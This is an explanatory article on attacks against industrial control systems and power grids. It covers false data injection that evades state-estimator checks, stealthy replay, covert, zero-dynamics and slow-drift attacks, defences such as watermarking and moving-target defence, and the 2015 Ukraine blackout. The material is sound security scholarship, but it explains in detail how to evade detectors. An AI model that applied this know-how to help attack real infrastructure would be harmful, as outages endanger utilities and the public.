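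*A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (2020) lists the possible results as higher generating costs, customers cut off to relieve the grid, and overloaded lines that trip. If several lines trip before anyone intervenes, the power cuts can spread.

The example depends on a line that is already at its limit, which well-run grids avoid. Under the N-1 rule, operators keep enough spare capacity for the grid to survive the loss of any one line or generator. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, tested load redistribution attacks on a synthetic model of the Texas grid with 2,000 buses. They gave the attacker complete knowledge of the grid and its dispatch software. No attack caused an overload while the rest of the grid was intact, even when they targeted the five most heavily loaded lines and transformers with false loads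 that differed from the true loads by up to 90 percent.

The attacks could remove the safety margin without the operator's knowledge. Chu and colleagues targeted 25 lines and transformers that would come close to their limits after a failure elsewhere. In eight cases, the attack would cause the target to exceed its limit if one particular other line or transformer failed. In one of these, the operator's software showed that the grid could survive any single failure, but that failure would have pushed the target line to 112 percent of its limit. Most of the overloads were below 10 percent, so a line would have taken some time to heat up and trip. One such attack required controlling the readings from more than 800 buses, almost half the grid.

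Chu and colleagues conclude that physical damage is conceivable but would take an extremely sophisticated attacker. They add that an attacker who can disconnect the second line could disconnect several more and black out the grid without any false data. This is a strong objection to the more alarming scenarios, at least for grids that follow the N-1 rule. An attacker could instead wait for a line to fail by accident. Such failures are rare, but the 2003 blackout began with several in one afternoon.

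Liu, Ning and Reiter worked with model grids, as did Chu and colleagues. Their evidence for the danger comes from mathematics and simulation, and neither paper names a real grid that has suffered this kind of attack.

### Hiding a line that is out of service

A state estimator also needs correct data on which lines are in service. If its model has the wrong status for a line, the residual is usually large, as MISO found in 2003. An attacker could keep the residual small by reporting that a disconnected line is still in service and altering the flow readings to match.

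*Masking Transmission Line Outages via False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Li and Li, 2015) tested such an attack against a second check, which uses phasor measurement units. These instruments measure phase angles directly and synchronise their readings using satellite time signals. When a line goes out, the angles across the grid shift in a pattern that depends on which line it is. The check calculates the expected pattern for each line, partly from ordinary meter readings, and identifies the failed line as the one whose pattern best fits the measured shift.

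The simulated grid had 39 buses and five phasor units. The attacker left the phasor units alone and falsified the ordinary readings, making loads up to 50 percent wrong. The check then identified the wrong line as out for 19 of the 24 lines tested. When the line between buses 25 and 26 went out, for example, its pattern fitted best before the data was falsified, with a mismatch of 0.035. The false data raised that mismatch to 0.070, and four other lines fitted better.

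This result is weaker than it sounds. Changes of 50 percent are far above the 20 percent that other researchers consider believable. Liu, Li and Li also counted an outage as hidden if the check identified the wrong line, but the phasor units would still have shown a sudden change in the angles. Operators might have known that a line was out without knowing which one. Chung, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Local Cyber-Physical Attack for Masking Line Outage and Topology Attack*, designed an attack to cause this confusion. The attacker physically disconnects one line, hides the outage, and makes a different line nearby appear to have failed, so that staff deal with the false outage while the real one continues.

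### What the attacker has to know and control

The proof assumes that the attacker knows H, and Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledged that power companies usually keep it secret. But they thought that an intruder could steal it from a control centre or trick an employee into revealing it.

The attacker may not need to know all of H. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* that, in the linear model with one flow meter on each line, the residual test only checks whether the angle differences around each closed loop add up to zero, as in the triangle. It doesn't protect a line that belongs to no loop. The attacker therefore needs to know which lines form loops and the relative values of the lines in connected loops, but not their actual values. In the triangle, it is enough to know that the lines are identical, and the factor of 10 doesn't matter.

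An attacker can also try to work out this structure from recorded readings, which researchers call a blind attack. Li and colleagues developed a method that does this for the linear model. For the full AC model, they found it almost impossible to identify the loops from readings alone, so the attacker would also need a map of the grid. Learning the structure from recordings usually takes hours or days, according to *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2019).

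An attacker must also control enough meters, because the false readings have to agree with every true reading that still reaches the estimator. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) points out that studies that ignore this requirement can exaggerate what an attacker could do. Controlling enough meters is much easier for an intruder who controls the SCADA server than for one who must break into substations one by one.

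Real grids are also not linear. In the AC model, the attacker must add

a = h(x + c) − h(x)

to the readings, so the right falsification depends on the grid's current state as well as on the intended error. This gives the operator an advantage, but an attacker who knows the estimated state can overcome it, according to *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026).

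An attack based on the linear model can become easier to detect as lines are more heavily loaded. If a line has no losses and the voltages are constant, the exact flow is proportional to the sine of the angle difference, while the linear model uses the angle difference itself. At 0.05 radians the sine is 0.04998, so the linear model is almost exact. At 0.5 radians the sine is 0.479, about 4 percent lower than the linear value, and that could leave a noticeable residual. Chu and colleagues used the AC equations to create their false readings, so non-linearity makes the attack harder but does not prevent it.

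H changes whenever a line goes in or out of service, so an attack based on an outdated H may leave a residual. Normally these changes help the defender only by chance, but some researchers want operators to change the grid on purpose to expose such attacks.

### Secured meters, phasor units and moving targets

The most direct defence is to secure some of the meters and their links to the control centre. Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always find an undetectable attack, so a defender has to secure at least n meters. Securing n is enough if their readings determine all the angles by themselves, because an undetectable attack would have to leave those readings unchanged and so could not shift the angles.

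In the triangle, securing any two of the three line meters would be enough. In the 300-bus system, the defender would have to secure at least 299 of the 1,122 meters. The readings must also reach the estimator unaltered, so encrypting them between the substation and the control centre does not help if the intruder can change them on the SCADA server.

Phasor units offer a second way to check the angles. A unit at bus 2 in the triangle would report 0.03 radians, while the false readings implied 0.02. But the units depend on accurate time, and Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids*, warn that counterfeit GPS signals can throw off their timing. On a 60-hertz grid, a clock error of 27 microseconds shifts the measured angle by 0.01 radians, enough to make the unit at bus 2 match the false readings.

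The third defence, moving-target defence, makes the attacker's knowledge out of date. Operators use small devices that hang from power lines to alter the lines' reactance (their opposition to changes in alternating current). The control centre updates H with the new values, but the attacker still uses the old ones. According to *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* (2021), such devices can typically change a line's reactance by at most 20 to 50 percent.

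Suppose operators raise the reactance of line 1–2 in the triangle by 25 percent. The flow on that line is then 8 times the angle difference instead of 10, and the consistency rule becomes P12/8 + P23/10 = P13/10. If the attacker still adds 0.1 to P12 and subtracts 0.1 from P23, the residual is about 0.013, below the threshold of 0.02, so the attack would usually still pass. A 50 percent change gives a residual of about 0.024, just above the threshold. The defence therefore needs fairly large changes or precise meters.

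It also can't cover every attack in most grids. Lakshminarayana and colleagues report that complete protection requires at least twice as many lines as unknown angles. The 118-bus test system has 117 unknown angles, so it would need at least 234 lines, but it has 186. The changes also cost money, because they push power away from the cheapest routes.

In *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, Xiao and Weng (2026) simulated the defence on the 118-bus system, with devices on about a fifth of the lines. Their method detected 98.5 percent of attacks based on the old line values, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and raised generating costs by an average of $1,700 an hour. An earlier method detected 95.7 percent and cost $5,300 an hour. Even at $1,700 an hour, keeping the changes in force all year would cost about $15 million. Some designs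 save money by changing the line values only after another detector raises an alarm.

These detection rates are averages over randomly chosen attacks, and a skilled attacker would look for attacks that the changes don't expose. An attacker might also learn the new line values if operators keep reusing the same few settings, which is why Xiao and Weng's method generates several plans for each situation. Lakshminarayana and colleagues cite an estimate that changing the values every few hours would be enough to keep attackers from learning them. But they note that nobody has adequately studied how the changes would affect a grid's short-term stability or wear out the devices, and that demonstrations on real grids are still lacking.

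## Replay, slow drift and the limits of physics-based detection, from 2009

A power grid's state estimator compares readings from many places at one moment. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) proved in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* that such a snapshot cannot reveal an attack that changes the process rather than the readings, because true readings always agree with one another. A check over time, such as the water balance for the example tank, can detect more attacks. Since 2009, control engineers have identified which attacks evade this kind of check, including replays like Stuxnet's 21-second loop.

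### Predicting the next reading

A detector that works this way needs a model of how the process moves from one reading to the next. Engineers usually write it as

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ

Here xₖ is the state of the process at reading k, uₖ is the list of commands and yₖ is the list of readings. A describes how the state changes on its own, B how the commands change it, and C what the sensors measure. The model also includes small random disturbances and sensor errors. For the example tank, the model is the water balance.

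A chi-squared detector takes the residual at each reading, rₖ, divides it by its normal standard deviation, σ, squares the result and adds up the last w of these squares:

gₖ = (rₖ/σ)² + (rₖ₋₁/σ)² + … + (rₖ₋w₊₁/σ)²

It raises an alarm when gₖ exceeds a threshold. (With several sensors, a matrix of variances replaces σ².) Suppose the tank's residuals normally have a standard deviation of 0.2 cm, and the detector tests each minute's reading separately. A threshold of 6.6 then gives a false alarm about once every 100 minutes, and residuals of up to about 0.5 cm raise no alarm. If the detector adds up ten readings, the threshold for the same false-alarm rate is 23.2, and a steady residual of just over 0.3 cm crosses it.

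A cumulative sum (CUSUM) detector has a longer memory. It keeps a running total, adds the size of each new residual, subtracts a fixed allowance δ for ordinary errors, and never lets the total fall below zero:

Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ)

The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold τ. Residuals too small to trigger a single-reading test can therefore add up to an alarm if they are larger than the allowance.

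### When a replay goes unnoticed

In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli studied how a chi-squared detector performs against replay attacks. According to Sinopoli's abstract for a *TRUST Security Seminar*, the attacker they considered works much as Stuxnet did, replaying readings from a steady plant while disturbing the process. Sinopoli compares this to intruders replaying security camera footage.

The detector receives the same false readings as the operators, and the controller calculates its commands from them too. When the replay begins, the detector's estimate of the plant usually differs a little from its estimate at the start of the recording. Each new reading multiplies this gap by the matrix

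(A + BL)(I − KC)

where L describes how the controller reacts to the estimate and K how far the detector corrects its estimate towards each reading. If repeated multiplication by this matrix shrinks the gap, the residuals soon look exactly as they did during the recording. With a single factor of 0.5, a gap of 2 cm is below 1 mm after five readings. With a factor above 1, the gap would grow and set off the alarm, but the matrix is normally of the shrinking kind.

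Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, tried a replay on a real rig of four water tanks and two pumps, which a computer controlled over a wireless network. They replayed old data from one level sensor, opened a tap ten seconds later and emptied one of the upper tanks. After closing the tap, they kept the replay running for 100 seconds while the levels recovered. The residual never reached the alarm threshold.

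The attackers replayed readings from only one sensor, so they had to know which tank they could drain without disturbing the other. An attacker who replays readings from every sensor doesn't need to know that.

### A secret signal in the commands

To detect replayed readings, Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal to the control commands, a technique called physical watermarking. The plant responds to the signal, so genuine readings show its effect, while a recording shows the effect of an older random signal.

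In the tank, the controller could vary the inflow at random each minute, with a standard deviation of 4 litres, or 1 percent of the normal flow. This moves the level by about 0.2 cm. The detector knows the signal and includes it in its prediction, so in normal operation the residuals don't change. During a replay, the prediction contains today's signal and the reading contains the old one. The two are independent, so both add to the variance of the residual:

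0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.12

That is three times the normal variance of 0.04. The average ten-reading total rises from 10 to 30, above the threshold of 23.2. Halving the random signal would lower that average to 15, and most totals would fall below the threshold.

A stronger watermark thus catches a replay sooner but disturbs the process more. Engineers measure the disturbance by the control cost, which combines deviations from the target with the controller's effort to correct them. In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) calculated this trade-off for a small electric motor of the type used in 3D printers. The watermark could have a variance of 0.87 square millivolts if the control cost was allowed to double, but only a twentieth of that if the cost could rise by no more than 5 percent.

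Aftabi and colleagues trained a program to adjust the watermark's strength, keeping it weak in normal operation and strengthening it when the residuals look suspicious. They tested it on the physical motor by replaying old position readings while reversing the commands. The detector's estimated probability of an attack reached 1 within five readings. They compared the method with fixed watermarks only on a digital copy of the motor, where the fixed ones either impaired control of the motor or were too weak to be reliable. The method worked in this test despite the delays and timing errors of real hardware, but one motor is much simpler than a refinery.

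Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, extended the idea to a camera-guided robot arm. A neural network predicts how the compressed camera image should change after each watermarked command. If the mismatch persists, a supervisor program stops the arm using its joint sensors, which the design assumes give true readings. They evaluated the system only in simulation. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026), which designs watermarks for plants that a linear model describes poorly, also relies on simulation.

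Watermark-based detection depends on the attacker not knowing the watermark. In *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro (2016) considered an attacker who eavesdrops on both the commands and the readings. By comparing the two, the attacker can learn how the plant responds, separate the random signal from the ordinary commands, and calculate the echo that the false readings should contain. They proved that an attacker who estimates the watermark exactly leaves the chi-squared detector with normal residuals. In simulations of a chemical process with four inputs and four outputs, the original scheme could not reliably detect such an attacker. They proposed combining several watermarks to make the signal harder to learn, and tested this in simulation too.

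The equipment that adds the watermark must also be uncompromised, as *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017) states. Satchidanandan and Kumar, in *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, showed that an attacker who controls a sensor but doesn't know the random signal cannot distort the readings much without being detected. This result applies well to a hacked gauge but poorly to Stuxnet, whose code sat inside the PLC and could have read a watermark along with every other command.

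### Attacks that no detector can find

A different detector may catch an attack that a chi-squared test misses, but some attacks are invisible to every detector that uses the same readings and commands. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011), also by Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, defines an attack as undetectable if the plant could have produced exactly the same readings in some normal condition.

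In 2011, Smith described one such attack, the covert attack. The attacker changes the commands, uses a model to calculate how the change affects each reading, and subtracts the effect. Suppose an attacker adds 0.1 m³ a minute to the tank's inflow. This raises the level by 5 cm a minute, so the attacker subtracts 5 cm from the level reading after the first minute, 10 cm after the second, and so on. The attacker also subtracts the added flow from the inflow meter's reading. The screen shows the level the tank would have had without the attack, and the tank overflows after 20 minutes.

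This attack is harder to expose than a replay because the readings are live. If an operator opens a valve, the displayed level responds correctly. A watermark doesn't help, because the readings still show the response to it after the attacker subtracts the effect of the extra water.

A covert attack requires an accurate model of the plant and access to all its commands and readings. *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2026) simulates a covert attack on a car's steering by an attacker using a linear model. The readings that reach the controller are close to normal, but small differences remain where the model doesn't fit the car. *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Taheri, Khorasani and Meskin, 2025) proposes coding the signals so that the attacker can't calculate the correction needed to hide the attack. Under certain conditions,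 the scheme needs only one secure command channel and two secure sensor channels. The evidence for it is a numerical example of a flight control system.

The other main kind, the zero-dynamics attack, works without falsifying any readings, by using commands whose effects cancel out at every sensor. In the four-tank rig, the sensors measure the levels in the two lower tanks, each fed by a pump and by the upper tank above it. Each pump also fills the upper tank on the opposite side. An attacker who speeds up one pump and slows the other in the right proportions can hold both lower levels steady while one upper tank fills and the other empties.

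To keep the effects cancelling, the attacker has to multiply the change in the commands by a fixed factor, ν, at every step:

aₖ = a₀νᵏ

The plant's physics determine ν. If ν is below 1, the attack dies away and does little harm. If it is 1.1, the change grows a hundredfold in under 50 steps. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo proved that an attack on a linear system is undetectable if and only if it acts entirely through such hidden motions. In their framework, the attacker may also falsify readings to cancel the attack's effects, as in a covert attack. They designed an undetectable attack to steal water from a reservoir in a standard computer model of a supply network.

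Teixeira and colleagues compared the attacks by what the attacker must know, overhear and control, and tried three of these four on their rig:

| Attack | Knowledge of the plant | Eavesdropping | Control | Result on the rig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | None, if all sensors are replayed | The readings to replay | Those readings, and a way to disturb the plant | Tank emptied, no alarm |
| Slow bias | Long-run response of the plant, controller and detector | None | Some commands or readings | Tank overflowed, no alarm |
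| Zero dynamics | Exact model of the plant | None | All commands | Tank emptied, then an alarm |
| Covert | Complete | Commands and readings | All commands and readings | Not tried |

The zero-dynamics attack emptied an upper tank in about 25 seconds. The alarm went off only after that, when a pump reached its limit and the attack's effects no longer cancelled out. Pumps with more spare capacity would have given the attacker more time.

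### Slow drift

The slow-bias attack is the easiest way to do harm without complete control. The attacker accepts small errors in the false readings but keeps those errors within the detector's tolerance.

Suppose demand on the example tank falls slightly, so that inflow exceeds outflow by 10 litres a minute and the real level rises by 0.5 cm a minute. The controller would normally reduce the inflow, but it doesn't react because the attacker holds the reading at 3.0 m. Each minute, the detector uses the latest reading and the metered net inflow to predict a level of 3.005 m. The screen shows 3.000 m, which gives a residual of −0.5 cm, and the single-reading detector tolerates it. The next prediction starts from 3.000 m again, so the residual stays the same. No alarm sounds, and the tank overflows after 200 minutes.

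The detector fails because it discards the discrepancy every minute. The discrepancy accumulates in a long-run volume balance, which starts from the level at the beginning of the shift, adds all the water that has flowed in since and subtracts all that has flowed out. After 20 minutes, the balance gives 3.10 m while the screen still shows 3.00 m. After an hour, the gap is 30 cm. By the time the tank overflows, the displayed level understates the volume in the tank by 2,000 litres.

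Errors in the flow meters add up in the same way. If each meter may be wrong by 0.25 percent, or 1 litre a minute, the balance can drift by 0.1 cm a minute without any attack. A drift of 0.5 cm a minute is distinguishable from this error, but a drift of 0.1 cm a minute is not, and even that slower drift would fill the tank in about 17 hours. An attacker who also falsifies a flow meter defeats the balance altogether.

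CUSUM works much like the volume balance. With an allowance of 0.2 cm and a threshold of 3 cm, the original drift adds 0.3 cm to the total each minute and sets off the alarm after just over ten minutes, when the real level has risen by about 5 cm. An attacker who knows these settings can use up the 3 cm at once, then continue at 0.2 cm a minute. The tank still overflows, but after 485 minutes instead of 200, which gives the staff nearly five more hours to notice something wrong.

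### Judging a detector by the damage it allows

No detector catches an attacker who always stays just below its threshold, so detection rates cannot show which detector is better. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) proposed measuring the damage such an attacker could do, defined as how far the attacker could push the process per unit of time without raising an alarm. They assumed the attacker knows the model, the test and the threshold, and plotted the damage against the average time between false alarms. If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one allows less damage.

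They applied the measure to a room-sized water treatment plant with real pumps and tanks. The PLC closed the inlet to one tank when the level reading reached 0.8 m, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 m. The attacker made the reading rise more slowly than the water. If the gap reached 0.3 m before the false reading reached 0.8 m, the tank overflowed. In 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each, a test that checked each residual separately allowed large spills unless its threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. CUSUM prevented any spill at a setting that gave one false alarm about every 170 minutes.

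Urbina and colleagues consider that rate tolerable, but it amounts to more than eight false alarms a day for one tank. The estimate is based on eight hours of normal operation, which means about three false alarms.

Another stage of the plant controlled the water's acidity by adding hydrochloric acid. At this stage, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of statistical test. A simple linear model with CUSUM caught every crude attack the researchers tried, including one in which the acid pump kept running while reporting that it was off. Against the attacker who knew the detector, a more elaborate linear model kept the pH above 5, the point below which acid damages the filters, for less than three minutes. The best non-linear model kept it above 5 for more than five minutes. Given enough time, the attacker got the pH below 5 in every case.

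They also recorded traffic from a large American water utility with more than 100 PLCs. Damage was lower when the model predicted a signal from both its own history and that of a closely related signal, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the two. CUSUM again did better than the single-residual tests used in most of the earlier studies they reviewed.

In a simulation of a power grid's frequency, false readings were more dangerous than false commands. An attacker who altered the commands sent to a generator could cause a large deviation, but a controller that responds to accumulated error brought the frequency back to 60 hertz. When the attacker falsified the frequency reading instead, the controller could not restore the frequency because it was correcting towards the wrong value. The attacker can also choose a false reading exactly, whereas the effect of a false command depends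 partly on how much electricity customers use in the next moment.

Designers must also decide what the plant should do when an alarm sounds. Some of the same researchers had earlier proposed that the controller ignore the suspect sensors and run on the model's predictions alone. With an alarm every few hours, most of those switches would be mistakes, so Urbina and colleagues argue that designers must first ensure a false alarm can never lead the plant into an unsafe state.

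## Ukraine, December 2015: blinded dispatchers and restoration by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power cut. Dispatchers watched mouse cursors move across their screens and open circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. The attackers then destroyed equipment that the dispatchers needed to see the grid and restore power. Unlike Stuxnet and the attacks that control engineers have studied since 2009, this attack did not depend on being hidden from the operators.

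The victims were three regional distribution companies: Kyivoblenergo, around the capital, and Prykarpattyaoblenergo and Chernivtsioblenergo in the west. An American government team travelled to Ukraine and interviewed staff at these companies and at three other organisations where intruders had caused no disruption. The team could not examine the technical evidence, according to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's response team for industrial control systems. SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, published a fuller account, *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). Members of the SANS team had seen some of the forensic data, and the two accounts agree on the main events.

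### Months of access

The attackers probably got in by email. Staff received Word and Excel files that appeared to come from Ukrainian authorities such as the energy ministry. Anyone who opened a file and enabled its macros (small programs inside the document) installed BlackEnergy, malware that gave outsiders remote access to the computer.

SANS and E-ISAC think the attackers had access for more than six months before the blackout. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) dates the possible start to May 2014, when Prykarpattyaoblenergo received an infected email. But that email was part of a campaign aimed at Ukraine's railway administration, so its link to the blackout is uncertain. ICS-CERT could not confirm that BlackEnergy played any part, since other remote-access malware could have served the same purpose.

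From the office computers, the attackers obtained user names and passwords for the control networks. These were all they needed to log in through the companies' own remote-access connections. At one company, they created new accounts weeks before the attack, which ICS-CERT notes would have warned anyone monitoring the accounts. The three companies used different dispatch software, so the attackers had to learn three systems. They also wrote faulty firmware (a device's built-in software) for communication equipment at the substations, and SANS and E-ISAC are confident that they tested it beforehand.

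The companies had firewalls, antivirus software and a programme of security updates. Robert Lee and Tim Conway, who both investigated the attack, argue in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack* that these were the wrong kind of protection, because opening a breaker from the dispatch software is a feature that no update can remove. Langner had made the same point about the PLC functions that Stuxnet used. Lee now heads Dragos, which published Lee and Conway's account and sells monitoring for industrial networks, so the company benefits when utilities conclude that ordinary office security is not enough.

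### An hour of opening breakers

At about 15:30, dispatchers at Chernivtsioblenergo saw their cursors start to move on their own. The attackers had taken over the workstations with remote-administration software already installed for legitimate use. The dispatchers could no longer use their keyboards and mice, but they could still see their screens, and Ukrainian operators filmed what was happening.

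At Kyivoblenergo, the attackers ran the dispatch software remotely and sent commands directly to the company's server, without needing the dispatchers' workstations. *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2017) puts the start of the attack on the second company at 15:31, while Idaho National Laboratory gives 15:35 for Kyivoblenergo. The attack on Prykarpattyaoblenergo came at about 16:00, again with moving cursors.

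The dispatchers tried to stop the attack. At 16:10, staff at one company disabled an administrator account the attackers were using, but the attackers continued with a second one. Staff later shut down the whole SCADA system and then the remote-access connection. One company blocked remote access in time to save only one substation. The attackers had also changed passwords on important systems, which kept staff out during the recovery.

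The attack lasted about an hour and ran through at least 17 local dispatch centres, according to Whitehead and colleagues, who work for a grid equipment manufacturer. They saw no sign of automation, since the cursors moved as if a person were controlling them. Lee and Conway estimate that the attack took 20 people 45 minutes, and say that the malware used in the Kyiv attack of December 2016 could do the same work in 45 seconds.

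At first the dispatchers suffered what MITRE calls a denial of control. They could not send commands while the attackers controlled the workstations, but they could still see the true state of the grid. SANS and E-ISAC call this a loss of control and conclude that it caused the blackout. Neither BlackEnergy nor the other malware opened a breaker. The loss of view came later and delayed the repair.

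### How the dispatchers lost their view

The most lasting damage was to the serial-to-Ethernet converters at the substations. Much substation equipment communicates over serial lines, an older type of connection, and the converters translate between those lines and the companies' networks. They carry readings to the control centre and commands back to the equipment. The attackers overwrote the converters' firmware with the faulty version. Neither the companies nor the manufacturer could repair the devices, so the companies had to replace them.

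Idaho National Laboratory estimates that disabling the converters cut off at least 16 substations. SANS and E-ISAC compare the tactic to blowing up bridges. Even with every control room computer working again, dispatchers could not see the breakers behind a disabled converter (loss of view) or close them remotely (loss of control). The repair required work at the substation.

The attackers also wiped computers at all three companies with KillDisk, malware that deletes selected files and corrupts the master boot record, which a computer needs to start. They chose machines used by managers, finance and personnel staff as well as those that ran the grid. A control room without its SCADA servers and workstations had no view or control of the grid until someone rebuilt those machines, even if the converters still worked. On some machines KillDisk only deleted logs, which destroyed evidence but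 left the operators' view intact. In at least one case it wiped the card that ran a substation controller's local display, so a crew sent there may have found no working screen either.

Thirty minutes before they opened the first breaker, the attackers tampered with one company's uninterruptible power supply, a battery unit that keeps computers running when the mains fails. According to ICS-CERT, they used it to schedule a shutdown of the company's main data centre for several hours later. Whitehead and colleagues identify the company as Kyivoblenergo. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, report that a critical control centre lost its backup power at 18:00, which fits that schedule.

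A power cut would normally cause only a temporary denial of view and control, because the computers could start again when the electricity returned. But KillDisk corrupted their boot records. A computer in that state can keep running for a while, but it cannot restart. Cutting the power therefore disabled wiped machines that might otherwise have stayed on, which turned the denial into a loss. Sobczak and Behr describe this as the moment when the staff, who had been spectators, became blind.

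At Prykarpattyaoblenergo, the attackers shut down the backup power for the internal telephone exchange. ICS-CERT reports that an attack on one company's telephone server cut off its communications with regional offices and substations. The attackers also overwhelmed the call centres at Prykarpattyaoblenergo and Kyivoblenergo with automated calls from foreign numbers, in Kyivoblenergo's case for three hours.

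Customers who report a power cut give a company information that does not depend on its SCADA system. Losing the telephones cuts off this information, but it is not a loss of view in MITRE's sense because no readings from the grid are involved. SANS and E-ISAC first thought the attackers wanted to block these reports, but later decided they more likely wanted to frustrate customers. The calls slowed the response. Whitehead and colleagues cite Kyivoblenergo's public statement that, with its screens off, it had no overview of the grid and could not take calls about where the power was out.

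The staff also gave up part of their view on purpose. They shut down SCADA to take control away from the attackers, but this also cut off their own readings and remote control. The loss lasted because damage to computers and converters kept them from simply switching the system back on once the intruders were out.

Phil Tonkin managed protection and control equipment at the utility National Grid in 2015 and now works for Dragos. In Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*, he says that utilities' emergency planning had covered a failed relay, lost communications or an operator's mistake. After the attack, utilities also had to plan for an adversary who caused several such failures at the same time.

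### Why the substation counts differ

Published counts of the affected substations run from 27 to 57, mainly because they cover different companies. CNN's *Scary questions in Ukraine energy grid hack* (2016) reported that Prykarpattyaoblenergo counted 27 affected substations of its own. SANS and E-ISAC cited CNN but gave 27 as the minimum for all three companies, and warned that it was probably too low.

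They also reported that Kyivoblenergo lost 30 substations, seven at 110 kilovolts and 23 at 35 kilovolts. Adding Prykarpattyaoblenergo's 27 gives 57, and Idaho National Laboratory's total of "at least 57" may be the same sum. If so, it leaves out Chernivtsioblenergo, and the true number was higher. ICS-CERT's figure of over 50 is consistent with 57 or more. Tonkin gives 30 for the entire attack, which matches the count for Kyivoblenergo alone.

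Kyivoblenergo gave the first estimate of about 80,000 affected customers. The total rose to 225,000 once investigators knew that the attackers had hit three companies.

### Closing the breakers by hand

The dispatchers could not close the breakers remotely, so the companies sent technicians to operate them at the substations. Kyivoblenergo's 30 substations were disconnected for three hours, and the longest power cuts lasted about six. The attack interrupted more than 130 megawatts of demand, or roughly 0.6 kilowatts per customer. SANS and E-ISAC rate the impact on Ukraine's power system as low because the blackout was short and affected only a small share of the country's consumers.

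The crews restored power quickly largely because they had done similar work before. Lee and Conway say that Ukrainian grid staff still knew how to run the system manually, as they did when lightning or a breakdown disabled equipment. ICS-CERT also credits this experience, and adds that the companies had no plan for an attacker taking over their control systems. They adapted their routine for ordinary faults instead.

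Manual restoration was possible because a technician at a substation could close a breaker without a working converter or SCADA server. Idaho National Laboratory notes that the attackers did no excessive damage to the grid. If they had wrecked transformers or breakers, knowing how to switch manually would have helped much less. They also attacked only local distribution. The high-voltage grid that feeds it was presumably still live, so crews had to reconnect customers but did not have to restart power stations.

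Other circumstances reduced the harm without speeding up the repair. Kyiv averages about −2 °C in December, but temperatures that day rose above 10 °C in much of the country. Many customers were used to power cuts, and hospitals and important government buildings had their own generators.

The control systems remained impaired after power was restored. ICS-CERT reported on 7 March 2016, eleven weeks after the attack, that all three companies were still working under constraints. Idaho National Laboratory says that staff were still operating breakers manually after more than two months, but this describes early 2016, not the end of manual work. Sobczak and Behr wrote in July 2016 that the worst-hit companies had spent months in manual mode because they could not trust their networks. Lee and Conway put the loss of automation at almost a year.

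During that time, a switching operation that once took a dispatcher a few clicks could require a trip to the substation. The companies had to replace the converters, rebuild the computers and be confident that the intruders were gone, because reconnecting a substation while the intruders still had access could have let them control its breakers again.

Lee and Conway say that people often mistake the six-hour restoration for a defensive success. Both men helped write the 2016 SANS and E-ISAC analysis, which called the Ukrainian response impressive. The two judgements are compatible because the staff restored the supply well, even though the companies' defences had not stopped the attackers from opening the breakers or destroying the control equipment. Dragos has a commercial reason to stress the weakness of those defences, but the 2016 reports support its account of a long recovery.

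### Would a more automated grid recover more slowly?

ICS-CERT warned that American infrastructure generally relies more on automation than Ukraine's did, and so needs a thorough plan for operating safely, or shutting down, when attackers have taken over the control system. Others go further and conclude that a more automated grid would take longer to recover from the same attack.

Staff who rarely switch equipment by hand lose practice, and a company that can operate its substations remotely may keep fewer people to send to them. Suppose 30 substations each need a visit that takes one hour, including the drive. Ten crews would finish in three hours, while three equally skilled crews would need ten. Restoration would take even longer if the staff had to look up procedures or could not operate some breakers on site.

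But the three Ukrainian companies were automated. SANS and E-ISAC think they were attractive targets partly because dispatchers could open breakers remotely at many substations. A company without remote control could not have suffered this attack. So the Ukrainian case is not evidence that old equipment protects a grid, but it does show that a company with remote control can recover quickly if its staff can operate the grid without it.

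The Ukrainian companies restored power in hours but needed most of a year to regain their automation. A highly automated utility might restore power more slowly but repair its control system sooner, if it had spare converters, clean copies of its software and help from neighbouring companies, all of which SANS and E-ISAC recommend. It would probably find so long a period without automation harder, because more of its daily work would have to change.

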